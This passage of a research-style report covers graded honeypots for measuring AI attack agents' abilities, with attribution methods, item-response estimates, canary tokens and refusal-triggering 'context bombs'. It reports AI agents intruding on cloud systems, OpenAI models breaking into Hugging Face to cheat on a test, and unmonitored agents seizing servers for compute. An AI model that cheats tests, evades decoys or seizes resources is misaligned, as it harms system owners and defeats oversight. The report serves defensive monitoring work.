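| Chose a tool in 348 milliseconds | Doesn't fit | Possible | Fits | Fits |
| Used unfamiliar tools correctly | Fits | Unlikely | Fits | Fits |
| A quarter of gaps under half a second | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Long pauses at changes of tactic | Fits | Unlikely | Fits | Fits |
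| Switched method after failures | Fits | Possible | Fits | Fits |

The timing rules out a person typing each command, but a script is harder to exclude. MCP servers describe their tools in a standard format, so a script could search the descriptions for the word "credential" and fill in the required fields. It could also work through a prepared list of ways to move data. The choice in 348 milliseconds may count slightly in favour of a script, since Reworr's test agents were allowed nearly five times as long.

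An operator could make the next such case clearer by giving the tools uninformative names and explaining them only in ordinary prose. A keyword search would then fail, but a language model could still work out which tool to use.

The last two columns are identical, so these observations can't distinguish an agent acting alone from one with a person in charge. A pause of 30 to 68 seconds at a change of tactic is long enough for a model to reason about its next step or for a person to type a new instruction. If a person chose the tactics, the session partly reflects that person's skill. Even an agent that chose its own tactics may not have been outside monitoring, because its owner could have been watching it.

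"Moderate confidence" is therefore a sensible verdict, but it's hard to use in a calculation. The US intelligence agencies' analytic standards separate confidence, which reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning, from likelihood. They define "likely", for example, as a probability of 55% to 80%. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Amazon didn't attach a probability to its phrase, and readers could reasonably take it to mean anything from 60% to 90%. A decoy operator who wants to calculate an estimate should record a probability for each explanation as well as a confidence level.

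### Speed without skill

A plain script can be just as fast as the MadPot visitor, whose speed attracted attention. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026), written by a honeypot operator, describes thefts between 29 August and 3 September 2026. The honeypots served configuration files containing canary tokens in the form of cloud credentials. On the first day, a machine in Tokyo collected 17 sets of credentials and tried them on Bedrock within ten seconds.

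That is about how long the MadPot visitor took to test its credentials. But this script only requested files from a list of common names, such as those where AI coding tools keep their keys, and collected whatever the server returned. To disguise the scan, it labelled its requests as coming from dozens or hundreds of different browsers and web crawlers, including xAI's GrokBot. It then tried to call one of Amazon's cheapest models, but every call failed because the decoy credentials carried no permissions. The honeypots did not protect the files, so stealing them would count for almost nothing on a graded scale.

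Other scripts are even faster. longform.social describes a machine that requested 1,139 different file paths in 19 seconds, or about 60 a second. In Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS*, an AI-run intrusion made 56 requests to Amazon's cloud in 141 milliseconds, an average of one every 2.5 milliseconds. A language model couldn't realistically have read each reply and composed the next request in that time, so ordinary software must have sent the burst, whether or not a model decided to launch it. The speed of such a burst therefore shows how fast the tool runs, and the decision to run it may have taken much longer.

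### Grouping visits by actor

Once the operator knows roughly what kind of visitors came, they need to group the visits. Threat analysts often use the *Diamond Model*, which Sergio Caltagirone, Andrew Pendergast and Christopher Betz published in 2013. It describes each intrusion event by four features: the adversary, its capabilities, the infrastructure it uses and the victim. An analyst who knows one of these can use it to find the others. For example, an analyst may trace malware to the server that controls it, then use the server's traffic to find more victims.

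On a decoy, the operator already knows the victim, so most of the grouping has to rely on infrastructure and capabilities. One distinctive tool can help a lot. According to SecurityWeek's earlier report on MadPot, Amazon found a unique signature in a Volt Typhoon payload and said it linked activities that would otherwise have seemed unrelated.

hrbrmstr grouped the credential thefts in a similar way. Six machines on Google's cloud, some on different continents, used the same script, the same false GrokBot identity and the same type of probe. On 3 September, someone also tried stolen credentials from machines on Amazon's cloud, with different software, and asked about email and text-message services instead of AI models. These habits matched a separate operation known as Bucklog. Even so, hrbrmstr couldn't tell whether the six Google machines belonged to one person or to several people sharing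 a tool.

Grouping visits by habit can also make one actor look like two. In the case on longform.social, one machine collected decoy credentials with a command-line download tool. Between 28 and 48 seconds later, another machine with a nearby address used the same credentials through a different program. An operator who grouped visits by software would have counted two visitors, but the unique credentials linked the visits. One actor could have used a separate machine for each job, or a thief could have sold the credentials to someone else.

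Accounts are no better than addresses for counting visitors. Techlomedia's *Hackers Used AI to Take Over an AWS Account* (2026) describes an intrusion in which attackers spread their activity over 19 identities in Amazon's cloud. Counting each identity as a visitor would have made one operation look like 19 and hidden how far it got.

Behavioural profiles help sort visits by type, but they help less with grouping visits by attacker, because two unrelated attackers can have the same profile. In *Attacker Attribution via Characteristics Inference Using Honeypot Data*, Crochelet, Neal and colleagues (2022) characterised honeypot attackers by motivation, resourcefulness, stealth, intention and originality. They found that more than 90% of the recorded data was relatively harmless. Filtering out that data could save an operator a lot of reading.

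### False flags and degrees of certainty

An attacker can also plant misleading clues. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea carried forged traces of a North Korean group's work. Researchers at Kaspersky exposed the forgery, and US prosecutors later charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack.

An analyst should give more weight to clues that are hard to forge. In the intrusion Techlomedia describes, the clues to AI use included session names like "claude-session", code comments in Serbian, invented account numbers and a reference to a code repository that doesn't exist. Anyone can type "claude-session", and a language model can write comments in any language on request. The invented details are somewhat better evidence that a model was involved, since people rarely make such errors by accident, but they don't identify the model or its owner.

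Some false claims are easy to check. xAI publishes the means to verify its crawler, so a single lookup can show that a request labeled GrokBot but sent from a rented Google machine is fake. The provider that rents out a machine may know much more, because it has account and payment records. An ordinary honeypot operator usually can't see these without the provider's help, which is another reason cloud companies are well placed to run graded decoys.

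Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that attribution is a matter of degree and that analysts should aim to reduce uncertainty. They describe three levels of analysis: tactical (how the attack worked technically), operational (what kind of operation it was) and strategic (who was responsible and why). Success depends partly on the time and skill investigators can devote to a case, and the political stakes influence how far they pursue it.

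A decoy operator often doesn't need to name the visitor. If a visitor gets past the 16-hour tier and is very probably an AI agent, the operator can warn that some agent has this ability without linking the visit to any other. To report that an agent is improving, the operator must be fairly sure that the earlier and later visits came from the same actor, though a label such as "actor 17" is enough. A government that plans to accuse another state or a company needs much stronger evidence of who was responsible.

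### Naming the model and harness

If the operator knows which model and harness a visitor is using, they can compare its results with calibration runs of the same combination. A visitor that does much worse than those runs may have a smaller budget, or may not have been trying.

An agent's statements about itself are weak evidence of its identity, as Eicher and colleagues found. Behaviour is more informative if the operator has records of known agents to compare it with. Suppose agent A opens with a certain series of commands in 60% of its calibration runs, agent B in 20% and agent C in 5%. If a visitor opens this way and the three agents were equally likely beforehand, there is a 71% chance that it is agent A (60 / 85).

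That calculation assumes that the visitor is one of the three. If there was instead a 50% chance beforehand that it was some other agent, and 15% of other agents open the same way, the chance that it is agent A falls to 46%. An operator who leaves out the possibility of an unknown agent will tend to identify every new model as the most similar known one.

The harness can leave traces of its own. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues describe attack tools that use one prompt to summarise what the agent has found, another to decide what to do next, and a third to write the command. The summary may omit a planted instruction, so an agent's failure to react could reflect its harness more than its model. One such tool, PentestGPT, kept only the last five commands in its history. A visitor that repeatedly forgets what it has just found may be using a harness with a similar limit.

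A decoy can also exploit a flaw in a particular harness. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes seven research honeypots that the security firm NebuSec built for ARTEX, the attack agent that Roh and colleagues also tested. In the laboratory, six of them made ARTEX run NebuSec's code inside its own container in 33 of 36 runs, and the seventh succeeded in all 8 runs. None used prompt injection. A visitor that falls for such a trap is probably using ARTEX or something built from it. However, the tests covered only one version of ARTEX, and running code on a stranger's machine raises the legal problems of striking back. A safer decoy would send the visitor no code to run and only record that it had fallen for the trap.

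Some tests that could help identify the model would also ruin its score. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found rare strings, which they call landmine tokens, that make certain language models hallucinate. Tracebit's context bombs can make an attacking model refuse to continue. A visitor's reactions to a series of these might narrow down which model it is, but once it starts producing nonsense, its performance no longer reflects its ability. The operator could reserve such tests for separate decoys, or use them only after the visitor has finished the graded tiers.

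Even correctly identifying the visitor's tool may not reveal who is using it. Groyz (2026), in *AWS Compromised by AI Agents in Minutes*, relays Google's report that a suspected China-linked group used two agent harnesses, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company. Both harnesses are openly available, so a visitor using Strix could also be a student.

### Many copies of one agent

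Analysts normally group visits by the visitors' habits, but most of these habits stop being useful when many agents share a model and a harness. The copies tend to write commands in the same style, choose the same tools and make the same mistakes. Two unrelated copies might even refer to the same nonexistent repository. Similar timing doesn't help either if both run on the same company's servers.

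Only clues that depend on an agent's own history can distinguish it from another copy of the same model. The simplest example is the use of a random password that the decoy gave to only one visitor. Two copies might both guess "backup-01" as the name of a server, but they wouldn't both guess a random string of 20 characters.

However, thieves can pass stolen passwords to others, as they probably did in Barron and Nikiforakis's experiment. To distinguish a sale from a return visit, the operator could also give each visitor a unique fact with no resale value, such as an odd folder name. A thief would sell the password but probably wouldn't mention the folder. A visitor that goes straight to the folder has either been there before or has access to the notes of an agent that has.

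Cryptographic keys can also help link visits to different decoys. An intruder that wants to return to a machine may install a public key on it, which lets whoever holds the matching private key log in. Anyone who finds the public key can copy it, so its appearance on two decoys only suggests that the same intruder visited both. A successful login with the private key is much stronger evidence, although several agents could share that key.

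Shared infrastructure may also remain a clue. Two copies that send stolen data to the same private server are probably working together, but merely using the same popular cloud provider is very weak evidence of that.

It is much easier to show from these clues that two visits are connected than that they are unrelated. A single agent that loses its memory after each session would look like several unrelated visitors. Copies of an agent run by the same owner might also never exchange information that the decoys could trace.

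How the operator should score the copies depends on whether they share what they learn. Twenty unconnected copies with the same harness and budget are almost as useful as 20 runs of a laboratory test, because they provide repeated attempts that a single unmonitored agent can't. Their combined success rate describes that type of agent, even if the operator can't tell the copies apart. But when agents share a chat channel, like the team on the MadPot server, one that gets past a tier may pass the solution to the rest, so 20 successes could represent only one discovery.

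## Computing an estimate from successes, failures and departures

Suppose the operator has attributed a set of visits to one AI agent. The agent got past the 15-minute, 1-hour and 4-hour tiers, stopped at the 16-hour tier and never tried the 64-hour one. With an item response model, the operator can calculate how likely each level of ability is, including levels well above 16 hours, which a naive estimate of 4 to 16 hours would exclude. The operator can also see how much the estimate depends on why the agent stopped.

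### The formula

The chance that an agent gets past a tier is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- **θ** (theta) is the agent's ability.
- **b** is the tier's difficulty.
- **a** is the slope, which sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tiers get harder.

Ability (θ) and difficulty (b) are both measured as the base-2 logarithm of human hours. One hour is 0, and each doubling adds 1, so the five tiers have difficulties of −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6. An agent has a 50% chance of success when θ equals b, so an agent with an ability of 4 has even odds on a 16-hour tier.

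This example uses a slope of 0.7, so each doubling of human time roughly halves the odds of success (exp(0.7) ≈ 2). The agent with an ability of 4 would clear the 4-hour tier 80% of the time and the 64-hour tier 20% of the time.

The formula comes from educational testing. Georg Rasch published a version in 1960 in which all questions have the same slope, and Allan Birnbaum later let the slope differ between questions. Once examiners know how hard each question is, they can compare pupils who answered different questions. A decoy operator needs to compare visitors who attacked different machines, because visitors choose their own targets.

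METR uses the formula to estimate the time horizons of AI models on about 230 software tasks, measuring each task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares ways of fitting the formula. A single slope shared by all the AI models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each. A shared slope also suits decoys, because one visitor's four or five attempts are too few to estimate a separate slope.

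### A worked estimate

The operator also needs a *prior*, a probability for each level of ability before the visit. Here the prior is flat, with every whole-number level from −2 to 8 (15 minutes to 256 hours) equally likely.

For each ability, the operator multiplies the chances of the observed results. With an ability of 4, the chance of passing the first three tiers is 0.985 × 0.943 × 0.802 = 0.745. The chance of passing those three and then failing the 16-hour tier is half that, 0.373.

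| Ability θ | Task with even odds | Chance of passing tiers 1–3 | Chance of also failing tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 15 minutes | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| −1 | 30 minutes | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| 0 | 1 hour | 0.079 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 2 hours | 0.198 | 0.176 |
| 2 | 4 hours | 0.378 | 0.303 |
| 3 | 8 hours | 0.578 | 0.386 |
| 4 | 16 hours | 0.745 | 0.373 |
| 5 | 32 hours | 0.858 | 0.285 |
| 6 | 64 hours | 0.925 | 0.183 |
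| 7 | 128 hours | 0.962 | 0.105 |
| 8 | 256 hours | 0.981 | 0.056 |
| Total | | 5.734 | 1.971 |

With a flat prior, the probability that the ability is at least 6 is the sum of a column's entries for the last three abilities, divided by the column's total. If the agent tried the 16-hour tier and failed, the last column applies, and the probability is 0.344 / 1.971, or 17.5%. If it never attempted that tier, only the three passes count, and the probability is 2.868 / 5.734, or 50%.

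In a case between these two, the operator may think that an agent reaching the 16-hour tier has a 30% chance of leaving for reasons unrelated to its ability. Each entry is then 0.3 times the value in the third column plus 0.7 times the value in the fourth, which gives 35.5%.

| Reading of the stop | Even odds or better on a 1-hour task | 4-hour task | 16-hour task | 64-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
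| Before the visit | 81.8% | 63.6% | 45.5% | 27.3% |
| Real failure | 98.5% | 85.8% | 50.8% | 17.5% |
| 30% chance of an unrelated departure | 99.1% | 90.7% | 65.9% | 35.5% |
| No attempt | 99.5% | 94.7% | 78.0% | 50.0% |

The operator sets the 30% chance of an unrelated departure before seeing how the visit ended. Some of the agents that stay will get past the tier, so unrelated departures make up a larger share of stops (about 55% in this example) than of arrivals. An operator who has read the log and thinks there is a 30% chance that this particular stop was unrelated should instead calculate 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 17.5%, or about 27%.

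### Why the lower bound is firmer than the upper bound

Whichever reading is right, the agent almost certainly has at least a 50% chance of succeeding at 1-hour tasks, and probably at 4-hour tasks too. The three passes support this, because an agent with an ability of 15 minutes would pass all three tiers less than 1% of the time. The figure for 64-hour tasks is much less certain, because it nearly triples between the first reading and the last even though the agent passed the same tiers in both.

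The upper end of the estimate also depends on the prior. Suppose the operator allows abilities up to 12, or 4,096 hours, with a flat prior. If the agent made no attempt at the 16-hour tier, the probability that it has at least even odds on a 64-hour task rises from 50% to 70.5%. If it tried and failed, the probability rises only from 17.5% to 19.7%, because a very able agent would rarely fail at that tier. An operator who has recorded no failures should therefore report a lower bound and say that the upper end comes from the prior.

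The slope has a similar effect. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour for Claude Opus 4.6, which implies a slope of about 0.4 on this scale. With that slope and a real failure, the chance that the agent has even odds on a 64-hour task rises from 17.5% to 31%, while the chance for a 4-hour task falls only from 86% to 83%.

Laboratory tests have the same problem when AI models stop failing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a test suite with six tasks of eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the upper error bar on its time horizon was very large. Without AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. Similarly, The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR put the model's 50% horizon at "at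 least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

### Departures as censored observations

An agent that attacks the 16-hour tier for twenty minutes and leaves has neither passed it nor shown that it couldn't. As with any censored observation, the record supports only a limited statement: the agent hadn't succeeded by the time it left. The chance of that is

1 − p × F(t)

where p is the chance of success with a full budget, such as a week of attempts, and F(t) is the share of those successes that come by time t. The operator can estimate F(t) from calibration runs.

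If only 10% of successes come that early, the chance that the visitor has even odds of completing a 64-hour task is 49%, almost the same as with no attempt. The chance falls to 42% if half of successes come that early, and to 25% if 90% do. If a visitor stays until 70% of successes would have come, the chance is 35.5%, the same as in the 30% reading, because the calculation is identical.

Late successes are common enough to matter. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AI models solved about 8% of the tasks only after testers raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. An agent that stops early may therefore have given up well before its calibration twin would have succeeded. The operator should measure t in commands or requests if possible, because an agent on slow hardware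 may do very little in an hour.

Human testers produce censored observations too. METR's usual method averages the times of people who completed a task and ignores those who failed, even though the failures show that the task can take longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the AI models' time horizons by 28–47%. Timing each tier by the median across all testers, including those who never got in, largely avoids this error.

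These corrections assume that agents of different abilities are equally likely to leave at a given moment. Missing data are harder to correct for when they are missing for reasons tied to the quantity being measured. For example, a survey underestimates average income if rich people refuse to answer more often than poor people, and surveying more people doesn't fix this.

Suppose the log shows no attack on the 16-hour tier, and the prior probability that the agent has an ability of 6 or more, meaning at least even odds of completing a 64-hour task, is 50%. If agents with that ability skip such tiers three times as often as weaker ones, the missing attempt raises the probability to 75%. If weaker agents skip them three times as often, it lowers the probability to 25%. The log can't distinguish these cases, and calibration runs may not either, because testers usually tell the agents in those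 runs to attack.

### Partial progress, time and repeated attempts

A visitor that gets halfway through the 16-hour tier has shown more ability than one that made no progress. The operator can score partial progress by placing checkpoints within a tier and using a version of the item response model with ordered scores, in which each further checkpoint has its own difficulty. Counting checkpoints alone would be misleading, because some can take much longer than others. In tests by AISI, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%) in a simulated intrusion, but these would have taken a human expert only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours for the whole intrusion.

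The operator also cannot treat reaching the 4-hour point of a 16-hour tier as equivalent to clearing a separate 4-hour tier. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open-weight reasoning models shorter and longer tasks that began with the same steps. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps the two versions shared. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists that came with the longer tasks. These were artificial tasks rather than intrusions, but the result is a good reason to calibrate each checkpoint inside the tier where visitors will reach it.

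The time an agent takes is weak evidence of a task's difficulty in human hours. METR (2026) warns against reading a time horizon as how long an AI can work by itself, because AIs are usually much faster than people at the tasks they solve. Time matters more when the agent fails, because the operator can use it to help estimate F(t).

Retries can make an estimate look far more certain than it is. After the agent in the example fails the 16-hour tier once, there is a 17.5% chance that it has even odds of completing a 64-hour task. Four more failures reduce that chance to less than 0.1% if the attempts are independent. But if the agent fails every time because it misreads the same error message, the chance stays at 17.5%.

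Repeated attempts appear to be far from independent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 AIs and 228 tasks. If the attempts had been independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Nguyen and Fithian therefore added a correlation between runs to their model, which gives less weight to large sets of repeats.

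By a standard approximation, if attempts at the same decoy have a correlation of ρ, n attempts carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ were 0.5, ten attempts would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of attempts would be equivalent to more than 2. An operator would learn more by offering the agent a different decoy of the same difficulty.

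Parallel attempts can inflate the estimate when the operator sees only the one that worked. If ten independent copies of a 4-hour agent (an ability of 2) each have a 20% chance against the 16-hour tier, the chance that at least one gets in is 89%. Recording that result as a single successful attempt would make the agent look much more capable than it is. If the operator knows that there were ten attempts, the correct probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, where p is each copy's chance of success, adjusted for any correlation between the attempts.

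### Lucky passes and leaked passwords

When all tiers have the same slope, the estimate depends only on how many of the attempted tiers the agent passed, not which ones. This makes the Rasch version easy to use, but it can also inflate the estimate. For example, a weaker agent might pass the 15-minute and 1-hour tiers, fail the 4-hour tier, and then enter the 16-hour tier with a leaked password. Because it has passed three of four tiers, it gets the same estimate as the agent in the main example after a real failure, a 51% chance of even odds on a 16-hour task. Leaving out the leaked pass lowers that chance to 19%.

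If the log reveals the password, the operator can drop the pass or score it as a much easier route. For leaks and lucky guesses that the log doesn't reveal, test designers have a remedy from multiple-choice exams, where a pupil who knows nothing will still get some questions right. They add a guessing term, c:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For a decoy, c is the chance that a visitor gets in without the skill that the tier is supposed to test. On a question with four options, where a guess can be right, c might be 0.25. Setting c to 0.1 for the 16-hour tier lowers the probability that the weaker agent has even odds on a 16-hour task from 51% to 41%. That is still twice as high as it should be, because a 10% allowance can't fully offset a leak that actually happened. Calibration runs give a rough value for c, but they can't account for a password that leaks after the decoy goes online,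 so the operator should also try a few higher values.

Capable agents sometimes fail very easy tasks too, and the basic formula gives those failures too much weight. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. The failures on short tasks had made the fitted curve too shallow. As one remedy, METR tried multiplying every predicted chance of success by 0.995, which gives even the best agent a small chance of failing any task. A similar ceiling would stop one careless mistake on the 15-minute tier from counting heavily against a visitor that goes on to clear harder tiers.

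### What breaks the model

The formula gives each agent a single ability, which works only if the tiers mostly test the same skill or if agents' skills rise together. The five tiers test different skills, so a single number may poorly predict the results of an agent with uneven skills. The operator could estimate two or three abilities instead, but would then need several decoys for each.

The time a task takes people may also be a poor measure of its difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's software tasks were about equally hard for AIs whether they took people 2 minutes or 30, but that longer tasks became steadily harder. If cyber tasks behave the same way, the 15-minute tier would be about as hard for an agent as a 2-minute one. They also see no reason to assume that the relationship will hold for tasks longer than those tested, which makes it risky to extrapolate to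 a 64-hour tier.

The mismatch can be larger outside software engineering. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate ordinary computer programs, found that 76% of the tasks people rated hard were hard for agents, but so were 44% of the tasks people rated easy. The mismatch would probably be largest for decoys that require a visitor to use a graphical interface.

Even where human time predicts difficulty well on average, tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, allowed for this variation and concluded that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten. A tier with only one decoy can produce the same error, since that decoy may be unusually easy for its length. The best protection is to include the calibrated difficulties' margins of error in the calculation and to convert the ability estimate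 into human hours only at the end.

The multiplication in the worked example assumes that, for an agent of a given ability, passing one tier doesn't affect its chance of passing another. If the same trick defeats both the 1-hour and 4-hour tiers, the two passes count as only one piece of evidence. Leaving out the 1-hour pass lowers the probability that the agent has at least even odds on a 4-hour task from 86% to 78%. Chained tiers are especially likely to violate the assumption, because an agent carries passwords and notes from one machine to the next.

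Errors are harder to guard against when an agent is unlike those in the calibration set, because a tier's difficulty may be different for it. An odd pattern of results can be a warning. Whatever its ability, an agent is 67 times as likely to pass the first three tiers and fail the fourth as to fail the first and pass the next three. The formula gives the same estimate for both patterns, but an operator should distrust it for the second. The operator can also test how well the method handles an unfamiliar agent by fitting the difficulties without one of the known agents, then checking whether that agent's estimated ability is right.

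### Published models of AI agents and attackers

Researchers have fitted item response models to security agents' results, but in controlled tests where the agents attempted every task. *CWE-bench* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to 11 agents that had each tried 250 tasks four times. On a task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success was 77% for the top four agents and 42% for the bottom five. The fitted difficulty of 66 tasks was above the strongest agent's ability, so the set could also measure stronger agents, which a graded set with only one 64-hour decoy could barely do.

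*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025) applied the formula to hacking tasks, using human time as the difficulty. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later did similar work with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had even odds of completing tasks that take a human about three hours when given two million tokens. That is an ability of about 1.6 on the scale used here. An operator can sensibly centre the prior on this value if the visitor seems to be an AI model of that generation, but the prior should be wide because the visitor may have a much larger token budget.

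Statistical models of human attackers' skill are older and simpler. Jiang, Chen and Ding (2010), in *On Estimating Cyber Adversaries' Capabilities*, proposed starting with equal odds that an adversary's abilities are high or low and updating them as evidence arrives. *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) uses three levels of skill, each with its own set of exploits. When an attacker uses an exploit outside a level's set, the probability that the attacker is at that level falls. This works well for people who rely on ready-made tools, but an AI agent can write an exploit during the visit, so it has no fixed set.

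The closest precedent for the worked estimate is Olsson's *Assessing Security Risk to a Network Using a Statistical Model* (2009). Olsson proposed recording successful and failed attacks on a honeypot with flaws at four levels of difficulty, then using Bayes' rule and a flat prior to estimate skill on a scale from 0 to 1. In a trial on an invented series of attacks, the estimated risk to a network fell after failures and rose after successes. The calculation behaved sensibly, but the trial couldn't show whether the estimates were accurate because the data didn't come from real attackers.

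Olsson estimated one skill level for the whole community of attackers. If half were beginners and half were highly skilled, the estimate would fall in between and fit neither group, so graded decoys need visits grouped by actor first. Olsson also relied on experts to assign the levels, and warned that a hard flaw can become easy when someone publishes an exploit for it. Runs of known agents can replace the experts' guesses, but the operator still has to watch for published exploits and remeasure a tier when one appears.

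## Why an attack can understate or overstate ability

The item response formula assumes that a visitor tried its best at each tier and succeeded through its own skill, but either assumption may not hold. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed honeypots with defences of varying difficulty to track how capable real attacking agents are. They also warned that attackers may recognise honeypots, avoid them or feed them misleading data. Some of these problems make an agent look weaker than it is and others make it look stronger, and an operator can't assume that the errors will cancel out.

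### Least effort and saved exploits

Attackers rarely do more than a target requires. In 2016 Rob Joyce, who then led the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, told a security conference that state hackers seldom need previously unknown flaws to enter large corporate networks, because other routes are easier and less risky. Someone who saw only the log of such an intrusion would underestimate even one of the world's most skilled teams.

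Graded decoys limit this error if the harder tiers have no easy way in, because an agent that wants what is behind a 16-hour defence has to get past that defence. But an agent may have an exploit that would work and save it for a better target.

Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev modelled that choice in *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014). Suppose that having the exploit available later is worth V to the attacker. The chance that it will still work later is P if the attacker leaves it unused and S if the attacker uses it now. Leaving out any discount for delay, using it on a target worth g makes sense when

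g + S × V > P × V, or g > (P − S) × V

If V is 100, P is 0.9 and S is 0.4, the target has to be worth more than 50. An agent that suspects a decoy will expect the defender to record the exploit and get the flaw fixed, so S might fall to 0, which would raise the threshold to 90. Suspicion therefore makes an agent hold back its best methods even if it isn't trying to look weak.

AI agents may save fewer exploits than people do, because V can't be much higher than the cost of finding a replacement, and that cost is falling quickly. The operator can reduce V further by using programs that nobody else runs, as in the two hardest tiers of the example set. An exploit for such a program is useless anywhere else, so the agent has no reason to save it.

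### Unwanted bait, refusals and small budgets

An attack can understate an agent's ability if the agent doesn't want what the decoy offers, because it won't work hard to get it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues sensibly suggest placing decoys near computing power, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency, which an agent would need to sustain itself. But the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 wanted to do well on a test and had worked out that cheating was the easiest way, according to McKerchar in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, so a cryptocurrency wallet would probably not have interested them.

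The operator can measure this effect by putting different bait on otherwise identical copies of a tier and assigning visitors to the copies at random. If visitors attack one copy three times as often as another, the difference must come from the bait or from chance. The method works only with many visitors, and a single loose agent may want something that no copy offers.

Safety training can stop an agent that is otherwise capable of the attack. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes 152 runs in which five models attacked a simulated company's cloud account. In some runs, Tracebit hid a short text on a sensitive topic in a decoy secret to trigger the model's refusals. The models gained full administrator access in 57% of runs without the text and 5% of runs with it. For Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable attacker, the rate fell from 93% to zero.

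The text also changed which models looked strongest. Without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed at least one attack path in 90% of runs and Kimi K2.6 in 80%. With it, Gemini's rate fell to 0% and Kimi's to 22%. An operator who saw only the runs with the text would have wrongly ranked Kimi above Gemini.

A graded set shouldn't contain such texts, but one could get in by accident. Dangerous biology was the topic that stopped Opus and Gemini, so a decoy that poses as an ordinary business is safer than one that poses as a medical laboratory, which might produce refusals that look like technical failures.

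Refusals also give little lasting protection. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) predicts that real attackers will use models without guardrails. An agent that refuses one step might also hand it to another model. The operator should therefore record an apparent refusal as a separate outcome, not as a failure.

An agent that is always short of computing power is less able, because ability includes the computing power it has now. This shortage makes an estimate too low only if the agent uses less computing power on the decoy than it would on a real target, or if it obtains more afterwards. An agent outside monitoring could obtain more overnight by taking over a few large servers, so an estimate should include the assumed amount of computing power, as far as the operator can infer it.

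### What suspicion did to human attackers

The best controlled evidence on suspicion comes from studies of people. In the Tularosa study, 139 professional red teamers, who attack networks to test their security, spent a day trying to break into a simulated company network. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues analysed the results of 123 of them in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021).

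Each participant had a separate copy of the network with 50 real machines. About half the participants also had 50 decoys on theirs. The decoys answered scans much as real machines did, but every exploit against them failed. Roughly half of each group was warned of possible deception on the network, which gave four groups of 28 to 35 people.

One measure of progress was how often participants attacked real machines with EternalBlue, a well-known exploit for Windows. The averages per person were:

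| | No decoys | Decoys present |
|---|---|---|
| Not warned | 3.87 | 2.90 |
| Warned | 3.82 | 0.87 |

The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the groups should have been about equally skilled. Yet the group with both decoys and a warning made 78% fewer of these attacks than the group with neither. Anyone who judged skill from the logs would have rated the first group far too low.

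The warning had almost no effect on this measure when there were no decoys. When there were decoys, it seems to have led people to investigate more and attack less. Warned participants touched a decoy sooner, after 12 minutes on average instead of 21, and triggered more scanning alerts. But only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of those who hadn't been warned. On a graded set, visitors like these would leave long logs with few real attempts.

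Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys. "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot," the participant reported. In the group that had been warned but had no decoys, some people blamed their failures on deception that wasn't there.

These results don't carry over directly to graded decoys. Participants made less progress partly because they wasted time on decoys that nobody could exploit, whereas graded decoys can be exploited. Participants also had one day and might have found more decoys with more time; more than half said their usual jobs lasted a week or more. *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation*, a later dissertation on the study's network traffic, supports the finding that decoys work better when attackers know about them and suggests that the effect lasts.

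### Whether AI agents notice canary tokens

AI agents currently seem easier to lure than people. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper on a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai, compares 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human red teamers. According to Horizon3.ai's summary of the paper, the AI attackers fell for deception more often than the people. The people fell for it about 37% of the time, according to *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026).

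Canary tokens also do well against agents in laboratory tests. *Webinar: AI Agents vs. Canaries* (Brucato, 2026) describes 951 runs in which ten models attacked a cloud account set up by Tracebit. In 95.9% of the runs that led to a compromise, a canary raised the alarm first, typically eight minutes before the first critical action. Thinkst reports that agents in every internal test tripped its newest decoy, a web server that offers to help a visiting agent and then asks it questions. One agent answered with a cryptographic key it had made up.

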